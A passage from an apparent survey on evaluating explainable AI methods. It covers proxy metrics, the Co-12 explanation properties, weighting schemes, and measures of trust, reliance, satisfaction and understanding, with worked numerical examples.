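There is some reason to use the product as a guess, because *When is correlation transitive* also proves that it is the average value of the third correlation if the three variables are, in a precise sense, random. But researchers don't pick metrics at random, and they often know something about what U and V contain. The bounds also assume that both correlations hold for the same methods and users, which two separate studies can't ensure. Even if 0.30 is correct, the metric accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in real performance.

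### Three questions and a matrix

To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim posed one question for each pair:

- Which proxy metrics suit which real applications?
- What must a simplified task preserve to keep the essence of the real one?
- Which factors matter in choosing a proxy metric for what people find to be a good explanation?

To answer these questions, they propose starting with a large matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how well doctors identified pneumonia patients under 30 using a decision tree less than four levels deep.

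Researchers could then look for patterns using matrix factorisation, a technique behind many film recommendations. It gives every task and every method a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists reproduces the known cells. Suppose two numbers are enough, representing speed and detail, and that a bedside decision needs (0.9, 0.1) while a compliance check needs (0.2, 0.8). A method that provides (0.8, 0.2) gets a predicted score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 at the bedside, but only 0.32 for compliance. Researchers could use such predictions to estimate the result for a new task before anyone ran a trial.

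Filling in a table of twenty tasks and twenty methods would require 400 results from real applications, which would be expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested shared collections of problems, linked to experts who had agreed to evaluate methods in their own field. They also guessed at the hidden factors that might explain the results, and researchers could check these guesses one at a time with cheap simplified tasks.

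The task-related factors they suggested include the user's time and expertise, whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, and which part of the problem statement is incomplete and how badly. A specialist may prefer a larger explanation that confirms facts she knows rather than a brief one. The method-related factors include the form and number of the explanation's basic units, how it organises and combines them, and how it expresses uncertainty. Form and number are hard to separate, since a typical past patient and a single blood pressure reading each count as one unit, but the patient contains far more information.

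Herman thought the search for hidden factors was worthwhile but saw a risk that the factors would partly reflect researchers' habits if the matrix covered mostly popular methods and convenient applications.

### What researchers have built since

Later work, much of it co-authored by Doshi-Velez, has taken up parts of this plan. Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants read sets of rules for recommending food to aliens. One rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a change in circumstances would alter it. A parallel version used medicines instead of food.

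Raising the number of new concepts from one to five added around 20 seconds to people's response times, and making the rules longer added around 10 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no consistent effect and never changed response times by more than a few seconds. Designers of such rule sets had worked on reducing the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, but these results suggest that the number of new concepts and the length of the rules would have been better proxy metrics to minimize.

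An explanation can define a name for a combination of conditions and reuse the name, or spell out the combination every time. Lage and colleagues found that people were roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster without names. They had expected names to help, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's remarks on organising an explanation also suggest. Perhaps a reader can find the answer more easily in one long line than in two short ones.

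The pattern was similar in both versions. Of 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one version, 19 pointed the same way in both and the other two were inconclusive. But the versions had the same logical structure, so their agreement is weak evidence about real kitchens or hospitals. Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. People rated the explanations that took longer as harder to use, though they may have disliked them partly because slower work meant lower hourly pay. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, with no underlying model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a faithful explanation could be kept this simple. They left to future work how the results relate to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

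For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explanation methods and 32 people with investment experience to rate twelve qualities of an explanation for up to six purposes, such as improving a model or auditing it. Faithfulness ranked first overall, but for judging what a system can do, ease of understanding ranked first and faithfulness ranked lower. The investors ranked compactness last, which casts some doubt on using sparsity as a proxy. However, Lage and colleagues' participants were slower with longer explanations, and people may not know what helps them.

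The experts' ratings varied with the purpose, but not significantly between applications such as hiring and medical diagnosis. This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea that tasks from different fields can have the same needs, although about seven experts per application is too few to rule out a difference. Liao and colleagues also concluded that if users need to know when to distrust a model, a simplified task should ask them which of its predictions are uncertain, which forward simulation doesn't do.

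Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose that a designer ask users what kind of explanation they want, instead of discovering the hidden factors from a matrix of results. The designer would write the users' answer down as a specification, then build a method that meets it or show that no efficient method can. A chemist, for instance, might ask for explanations in a query language that chemists already use to describe molecules.

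This avoids the expense of the matrix and would give a proxy metric a clear target. But it assumes that users can state what they need, which is doubtful when the problem statement is incomplete. One of Naik and Turán's own examples illustrates this difficulty with an earlier system that explained a probabilistic model through arguments for and against its conclusion. They concede that the system's formal rules for deciding which arguments win are not a particularly good match for how people argue.

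The closest thing to an affordable version of the matrix replaces most of the people with simulations. Nofshin and colleagues note that a recent survey lists over 100 formal definitions of explanation properties, far too many to test on people, so they trained simple decision trees to act as users. They gave these simulated users explanations that were faithful, sparse, robust (meaning similar for similar inputs), or both sparse and robust. The simulated users did best with faithful explanations when detecting a forbidden feature, and with robust ones when predicting the effect of a change. For predicting the model's output, faithful and sparse explanations worked equally well, unless the simulated user could use only two features, in which case sparse ones worked better.

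The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Real participants confirmed 7 of them, and none came out reversed. Among the better-performing half of participants, 13 held. The second figure deserves less weight because a typical condition had ten people, and the researchers picked the top half by the same scores they were comparing. Under time pressure, which was expected to favor sparse explanations, none of the five predicted differences appeared among participants as a whole. The participants were lay people making judgments about fictional aliens, so the confirmed differences link formal properties to performance on simplified tasks. Whether they extend to a loan officer's decisions still needs to be tested.

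## Tests without people: splitting explanation quality into properties

Nofshin and colleagues varied faithfulness, sparsity and robustness separately, but explanations have many other properties. Researchers have often skipped such distinctions and simply called a method interpretable or not. Nauta and colleagues argue that quality has several parts and comes in degrees, so a single verdict can leave out a serious fault. For example, a heatmap that highlights the snow behind the wolves is faithful to the wolf classifier but implausible to people.

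Separate scores also let a researcher find a method's weak point, compare methods on the same terms, or train a model to do well on a chosen property.

### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues reviewed the conceptual literature on good explanations and merged overlapping terms into twelve properties, which they call Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". Six mainly concern the content of an explanation, three its presentation and three its user.

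They also collected the ways 361 papers had measured these properties without a user study. The table gives one such test for each property, and the last column gives the number of papers the review cites for that test.

| Group | Property | Meaning | One computed test | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Delete features in order of importance and record how quickly the output changes | 31 |
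| Content | Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | Count how often a simple stand-in for the model, such as a small decision tree, gives the same output | 24 |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs have identical explanations | Compare the explanations of two models that always give the same outputs | 2 |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Add slight noise to an input and compare the explanations | 19 |
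| Content | Contrastivity | It separates this outcome from other possible ones | Compare the heatmaps for two possible labels of one image, which should differ | 6 |
| Content | Covariate complexity | People can understand its features and how they interact | Check whether a learned feature always matches the same object part, such as a beak | 24 |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short | Count the features or rules | 39 |
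| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Measure how closely generated images or text resemble real ones | 3 |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate information about certainty | Check whether results are less accurate where the stated uncertainty is higher | 2 |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs | Add up how hard the changes it suggests would be for the user | 2 |
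| User | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe | Measure the overlap between a heatmap and an outline that people drew around the object | 62 |
| User | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it | Measure how much explanations improve after feedback | 2 |

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have one without the other. A heatmap that highlights a single pixel may be correct, because the model does use that pixel, but it leaves out nearly everything else the model uses. Highlighting the whole image would make the heatmap complete but incorrect, because it would also mark pixels that don't matter.

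The decision-tree test causes similar confusion. Nauta and colleagues call its result fidelity, a word that other researchers use for faithfulness, and some papers present the result as evidence of correctness. But the test only compares outputs, and a tree can reach the same outputs as a neural network in a different way. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can build another that gives the same output on every example but has completely different heatmaps.

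Other tests can reveal one fault in an explanation without ruling out others. In one check on correctness, a researcher scrambles the model's parameters and looks at whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't be describing what the model learned, but a change doesn't show that it is correct.

Nauta and colleagues found at least one computed test for every property, but some of these tests need human input. Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and contrastivity concern the explanation and the model, so a computer can test them directly. A computer can also measure compactness by counting, but a reader has to decide how short is short enough. Tests of covariate complexity and coherence often use labels or outlines that people supplied in advance. To test the context property, someone has to assign a cost to each change an explanation suggests. For a loan applicant,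 for example, becoming younger has an infinite cost, and raising her income by 50,000 should cost more than raising it by 5,000.

Computed scores only partly measure the remaining properties. Testing controllability requires live feedback from people, although the review counts them as part of the system. Testing composition also requires readers, because a realistic picture may still confuse them. A formula can check whether a stated probability is accurate, but not whether the user understands it.

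### Which properties researchers test

Nauta and colleagues found that about 180 of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method evaluated it quantitatively. Of these, 73 tested only one property, often coherence, and most tested no more than two. Coherence and completeness were tested most often, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity.

Coherence is an odd property to favour, because the snow heatmap would score badly on it and the output of an edge detector could score well. A high coherence score is therefore weak evidence about the model unless a separate test has shown that the explanation is correct.

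Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed a computed measure and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Measures in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer. Some researchers build that answer into artificial data, but others take it from people's annotations, which Dembinsky and colleagues warn tend to reflect plausibility more than faithfulness.

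They also reduced the properties to seven, leaving out several that are hard to express as formulas, such as controllability. Faithfulness has the most measures, with 18 groups devoted to it and three more that partly cover it. They suggest comparing results with those of random explanations, because few measures of any property come with a threshold for a good score. They add that some methods optimise a measure while constructing the explanation. For example, a counterfactual method that searches for the smallest change to an input will do well on a test of how small its changes are.

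Researchers can easily turn property scores into claims about people. In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) converted time series, such as records of a patient's vital signs, into short sequences of codes before classifying and explaining them. They used Co-12 to help choose three computed tests, which they say cover correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence: perturbing the input, comparing implementations, and measuring agreement between explanation methods. They also found that the codes made explanations much more compact, and concluded that this enhances human interpretability. None of the three tests involves a reader, so that conclusion assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

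### A scheme with three properties

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, manage with three properties:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they are studying.

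Descriptive accuracy is close to correctness in Co-12, and relevancy is close to context. Predictive accuracy has no counterpart in Co-12, because Nauta and colleagues wanted to evaluate explanations, not models. Murdoch and colleagues include it because they want to use the model to learn about the world, which a bad model doesn't represent well even if the explanation describes the model faithfully. In their terms, the snow heatmap has high descriptive accuracy, but the wolf classifier would have low predictive accuracy on more varied photographs.

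Predictive and descriptive accuracy can conflict, because a simple model is easier to describe accurately but may predict less well. Murdoch and colleagues use relevancy to settle these conflicts. Someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy, while an engineer looking for better input features may only want to improve the predictions. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different explanation of the same model, though the explanations should be consistent with each other. All of these explanations require stability. If a small change in the training data changes a model's coefficients, nobody should interpret them.

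Three properties are easier to remember than twelve, but the shorter scheme relies heavily on relevancy. Relevancy depends on the audience and the problem, so someone still has to find out what the audience needs.

### Which properties matter for which use

Liao and colleagues surveyed experts and investors to find out. To recruit the experts, they contacted 25 researchers who had published widely on explanations and asked them to pass the survey on. Each expert considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The investors were crowd workers who stood in for end users, and they considered only the investment application. Before the survey, they learned the criteria through practice questions about film recommendations.

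Participants rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The experts did this for six contexts of use: improving a model, judging what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting its behavior, learning about the subject, and auditing the model. The end users skipped model improvement because most had no experience of it. The criteria overlap with Co-12 but add translucence, which means that an explanation makes its limits clear.

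These are some of the average ratings for both groups combined:

| Criterion | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Translucence | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Communicating the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Coherence | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |
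| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

The rank of completeness changed most with the context. It was near the bottom for making a decision, where people usually want to understand a single prediction, but third for auditing. Participants rated stability highest for learning about a subject, presumably because they wanted patterns that would hold in other cases.

The ratings fit poorly with what researchers had been testing. Participants rated coherence near the bottom, although the Co-12 review found it was among the most frequently tested properties. They rated communicating uncertainty near the top, but the review found only two papers that had tested confidence information.

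Experts and end users also differed. For judging what an AI can do, end users rated personalisation 4.28, tied with ease of understanding for their highest rating, while experts rated it 3.63. For making a decision, experts valued being able to ask follow-up questions more than end users did. Liao and colleagues suggest that end users may prefer a system that provides the right explanation without prompting. These figures are rough because there were so few participants.

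### When two properties conflict

Liao and colleagues propose using such ratings as weights. A researcher would score a method on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance in the intended context, and add up the results.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A company's model ranks job applicants using 50 inputs. One explanation lists the three most important inputs, which account for 45 per cent of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Another lists 30 inputs, which account for 98 per cent. Compactness is the share of the 50 inputs that an explanation leaves out, and completeness is the share of the attribution that it covers.

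The weights are the experts' survey ratings, scaled to add up to 1. For judging what an AI can do, the experts rated compactness 4.00 and completeness 3.23, which gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. For auditing, the ratings were 3.03 and 4.37, which gives weights of 0.41 and 0.59.

| | Three inputs | Thirty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Completeness | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Total for judging what the model can do | 0.72 | 0.66 |
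| Total for auditing | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The short explanation scores higher for a manager who is getting to know the model, and the long one scores higher for an auditor. The ranking flips when the weight on compactness falls just below one half, and the explanations and the model provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that point.

The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the researcher measures compactness as one divided by the number of inputs, which is just as reasonable. The short explanation now scores 0.33 for compactness and the long one 0.03. The manager's totals become 0.39 and 0.46, so the long explanation now has the higher total for both users. Dembinsky and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way of combining scores.

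Adding up scores also lets a high score on one property offset a fatal weakness in another. The auditor, like the bank's compliance staff, may need to see a minor input such as gender, and being compact doesn't make up for leaving it out. A minimum standard for completeness would suit her better than giving completeness a weight in the total score.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether combinations of computed scores could predict people's ratings, which would allow weights to be fitted to those ratings rather than chosen. Even the best models accounted for only a limited part of the variation in ratings, and adding more scores often made the predictions worse.

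### Do better scores help users?

Even with the right weights, a high total would matter little if the properties made no difference to users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether correctness makes a difference by setting it at exact levels.

Their 200 participants looked at jagged lines, each containing a peak or a valley that determined how a simulated AI classified the line. Random bumps of similar size made this feature hard to find, so participants needed a heatmap to locate it. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley. Some participants saw heatmaps that covered exactly the right stretch of the line. Others saw heatmaps shifted sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the heatmap overlapped with that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's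 classification of 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. People did clearly worse when the explanations' correctness fell from 100 to 70 per cent, but the comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Lowering correctness from 70 to 55 per cent made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop in performance of ten percentage points or more. A method could therefore gain 15 points on a correctness measure without noticeably helping anyone.

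Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, and many of the others did about as well as guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI used. Some participants across the experiment described only the coloured areas and not the line underneath, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

Earlier comparisons of real explanation methods also give the objection some support. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues that tested several image tasks and found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model's output. But the methods it compared also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of correctness.

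Supporters of faithfulness tests can reply that even a short, stable explanation may mislead users if it misdescribes the model. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues advise anyone in doubt to prioritise faithfulness when trustworthiness is the concern. The heatmap experiment is consistent with that advice, since nobody whose heatmap was 70 or 55 per cent correct got more than 75 per cent of the predictions right. However, every participant had a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help. An experiment by Morrison and colleagues, also cited by Baer and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of harm. Deliberately incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially those who weren't experts.

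Users can't be relied on to notice an incorrect explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not they are correct. User satisfaction therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

*XALIGN* (2026) takes a common middle position, that faithfulness and stability are necessary but don't guarantee a useful explanation. "Necessary" is a little too strong, since the doctors in the invented hospital only needed the explanation to be right about asthma. A user needs the explanation to be right about whatever she acts on. An auditor rarely knows in advance which part that will be, so she has more reason to insist that the whole explanation be faithful.

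### Stating the problem first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that most explanation methods were never designed to solve a stated problem, so there is no standard for judging whether their output is correct. The original LIME paper, for instance, doesn't define which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance.

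They illustrate the consequences with suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions but carry no information about the outcome on their own. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a good model uses age to remove that variation.

Suppose the risk depends only on how far a patient's blood pressure is above normal for her age. In this example, with invented numbers, a patient has a reading of 150, and 130 is normal at her age, so the model calculates an excess of 20. An older patient with a reading of 160, where 140 is normal, has the same excess and the same risk. A researcher then tests the importance of age by hiding the first patient's age and substituting the average normal reading, 120. The calculated excess rises to 30, and age appears to be important.

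A doctor who saw this result could easily conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease, which is false. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP and many other methods can give suppressors a non-zero score. Deletion tests, which are meant to check whether an explanation is correct, don't detect the problem because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse.

Whether the score for age is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to know which inputs she can remove should keep age, so a high score is useful to her. A doctor looking for risk factors needs a method that gives age a score of zero. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on gender because gender helps to predict performance, or because the model is removing the influence of gender from other inputs. An auditor needs to know which reason applies, but even a complete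 and faithful list of scores may not show it.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal requirement. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known correct answer. They would improve properties such as robustness last. For the doctor, one requirement might be that a feature receives a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the disease. Some newer methods meet this requirement under specified conditions.

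This would give correctness a clearer meaning than it has in Co-12, but it would be hard for researchers to do. They often need to know how the variables in their data influence each other, which they can rarely learn from observation alone, and artificial data can't reproduce every feature of a real setting. As with Naik and Turán's specifications, users must also be able to say what they need. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal proof can show that a requirement captures what users meant, and they recommend that people from several disciplines and professions draw up requirements together.

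## Tests with people: trust, satisfaction, understanding and task performance

Even a requirement that several professions have agreed on may miss what users need, so researchers eventually have to test explanations with people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that did this and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, performance and usability, a broad group that includes satisfaction.

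| Measure | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Do people expect the model to help them? | Agreement with "I am confident in the tool" |
| Satisfaction | Do people feel the explanation is good enough? | Ratings of its detail and usefulness |
| Understanding | Do people know how the model behaves? | Predictions of what it will do |
| Performance | Do people do the task well with the model? | Correct decisions, time taken, errors caught |

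Researchers can use all four with lay people on a simplified task or with doctors on a real one.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that a good, satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning her understanding of the system, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If this always held, a short satisfaction questionnaire could replace a long trial. Researchers can only test the hypothesis if they measure satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately.

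### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve her goals when she faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that results from the system's advice. A doctor may follow advice she doubts because she has no time to check it, or trust a model and still prefer her own judgement. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task all affect reliance, so measuring it can't replace measuring trust, or the reverse.

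Researchers have often used the word "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues compare an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations increased trust, with one by Cheng and colleagues, in which they didn't. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a model's prediction about whether a hotel review was genuine. Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions. The results don't contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

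More trust or reliance isn't necessarily better. Over-reliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the system is. Calibration requires different judgments in different tasks. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) points out that someone with a decision aid has to judge each piece of advice, whereas someone in a self-driving car has to decide whether to trust the system as a whole.

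### An example with 100 decisions

Suppose two groups use the same model with different explanations. Each person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model is right on 75 of them. People in group A always follow the model. Each person in group B accepts 69 of its right answers and rejects 15 of its wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one.

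Two formulas describe how people use the advice:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers from the model

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers from the model

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 |
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 79% |
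| Over-reliance | 25/25 = 100% | 10/25 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 0/75 = 0% | 6/75 = 8% |

Now suppose group A rates its trust in the model at 6.5 out of 7 and group B at 5. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would choose group A's explanation, even though group A makes nine more mistakes than group B. The bank could replace group A with the model and get the same decisions. Group B may have given a lower rating because the model is wrong a quarter of the time.

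The agreement rate is misleading in the same way, since it is also higher for group A. Someone who agrees with this model 79 times could get anywhere from 54 to 96 decisions right, depending on which answers they accept. Over-reliance isn't enough by itself either, because someone who rejects every answer has no over-reliance but gets only 25 decisions right.

The two rates together determine the score:

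share correct = 0.75 × (1 − under-reliance) + 0.25 × (1 − over-reliance)

For group B, this is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.84. If the model were right 95% of the time and group B's rates stayed the same, the score would be 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.90. The group would then do worse than the model alone, because it would reject more right answers than wrong ones. People therefore have to be more selective in overruling a more accurate model.

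Agreement can also overstate the model's influence, because people may have reached the same answer without it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) therefore looks separately at cases in which the user's first answer differed from the model's. Suppose people in group B first answer alone and get 73 of 100 decisions right. Their answers match the model's in 62 cases. In the other 38, the model is right in 20 and they are right in 18. After seeing the model's advice, they switch to its answer in 14 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 3 of the 18 where it is wrong.

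Three measures describe these changes:

- The switch fraction is how often people adopt the model's answer after disagreeing with it, here 17/38, or 45 per cent.
- Relative positive AI reliance is how often they switch when the model is right, here 14/20, or 70 per cent.
- Relative positive self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right, here 15/18, or 83 per cent.

The group agreed with the advice in 79 cases but changed their minds in only 17 of them. The advice caused only 3 of the 10 errors that count as over-reliance. In the other 7 cases, people had made the same mistake on their own.

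For numerical estimates, Scharowski and colleagues suggest measuring weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If she values a house at $200,000, sees the model's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. As with the switch fraction, a high weight is good only if the advice is good.

### Trust questionnaires

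Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a review of 90 studies, found that 60 mainly used surveys and questionnaires, while the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Some researchers ask people whether they agree with a single statement. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) warns that this is usually less reliable than asking several questions and reduces a complex attitude to one answer.

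The most common trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, was designed for automation in general. Seven of its twelve statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers often reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested whether trust and distrust can be combined into a single score. Each of their 1,485 participants watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still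 not well by every criterion, so Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining them.

A combined score can hide important differences between users. In an invented example, one user chooses 4 out of 7 for every statement because she has no opinion. Another chooses 6 for every statement because she trusts the model with ordinary loans but is wary of it with unusual ones. Their combined scores are 4.0 and 4.3, although the second user has strong views and may have a good idea of when to check the model.

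Hoffman and colleagues also put together an eight-item trust scale, mostly from older questionnaires. In the video experiment, its items fit a single score. People gave the good chatbot an average of 3.55 out of 5 and the bad one 1.73, which is good evidence that the scale responds to large differences in how well a system works. But the failures were obvious and the experiment didn't test explanations, so it doesn't show that the scale can detect the smaller effects of changing an explanation.

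Users also score higher on some of the scale's items by trusting the tool too much. In one item, users rate whether they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Someone who understood the loan model should disagree, since it is wrong on a quarter of cases. In another, users rate whether they are wary of the tool, and wariness lowers the score. So Group B could score lower because it understands the model better.

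A trust questionnaire can show whether people are willing to depend on a system and how their attitude changes after they see it fail. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the questions during an experiment to track such changes. To find out whether the trust is deserved, a researcher also has to compare it with the system's performance record.

### Satisfaction scales

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge in advance with a checklist. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. They rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that the explanation:

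- helps them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

The last two statements come close to measuring calibrated trust, but they only measure what users believe. Someone in group A could strongly agree that the explanation lets her judge when to trust the model and still accept all 25 wrong answers.

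Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but on limited evidence. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explanation researchers which of nine proposed items were essential or useful, and dropped one, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Answers were consistent across items, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect consistency. This supports the scale's reliability, but people could be consistently wrong about how well they understand something.

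They then asked eight students and junior researchers at their own institute to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone directions. The good ones scored higher on average, 42.75 against 30.00, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 42.75 average exceeds 40, the maximum on the published scale of eight five-point items, so this test must have been scored differently. Experts had written the good explanations, and the team had written the bad ones, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Telling these apart is easier than comparing two plausible explanations of a machine-learning model.

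The scale is still used. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, gave participants all eight items, with slightly changed wording. Other scales also have little evidence behind them. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which presents an alternative, notes that the evidence for the ten-item System Causability Scale comes from one small pilot study in medicine.

Satisfaction ratings may also reflect a general impression more than particular qualities of an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of explanations for 30 scenarios and found that satisfying explanations also tended to get high ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Complexity was an exception, as people were most satisfied with explanations that were neither too simple nor too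 complex. If most ratings rise and fall together, researchers can't easily use them to find out what to improve. The impression may also come from something other than the explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that people's ratings of a practice session were more closely related to how well they did on a later test than to the explanations they received.

Satisfaction matters because people can ignore a tool they dislike, however accurate it is. Hoffman and colleagues recall that doctors would not accept diagnoses from early medical expert systems on faith, so developers added explanations. They suggest that the most direct test of a system may be how easily its intended users adopt it. But they expect many users to adopt a system even if its explanations are shallow, so adoption shows that people want the tool, not that it improves their work. In the loan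 example, a bank's staff could love group A's explanation even though it added nothing to the model's accuracy, or refuse to use group B's, in which case the bank would get no benefit from it.

*Position* (2020) argues that satisfaction ratings work for one or a few explanations but not for large numbers of them.

### Felt and tested understanding

A researcher can ask people whether they understand a model or give them a task that requires understanding. The first approach measures how well people think they understand the model, with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Chromik and colleagues, cited by Rong and colleagues, found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after having to apply it. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

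The usual test of understanding is forward simulation, but Rong and colleagues list several others:

- In relative simulation, people choose which of several inputs will get the highest score from the model.
- In a feature importance query, they say which features the model uses.
- In a marginal effects query, they say how a change in one feature would affect the output.
- In failure prediction, they try to identify the cases that the model gets wrong.

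Failure prediction is the most relevant to over-reliance. Suppose most of the loan model's errors involve self-employed applicants. Someone who knows this can check those cases and accept the rest, even if she can't reproduce the model's calculations.

These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which counterfactual simulation revealed differences between explanations but forward simulation did not.

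More detailed methods show what people get wrong as well as how often. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to think aloud, draw a diagram of the system or find mistakes deliberately placed in an explanation. The researcher can split each answer into claims and count how many also appear in an expert's account. In their example, an explanation of cruise control contains six claims, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of them has given half of the explanation, and the missing claims show what the user did not learn from it.

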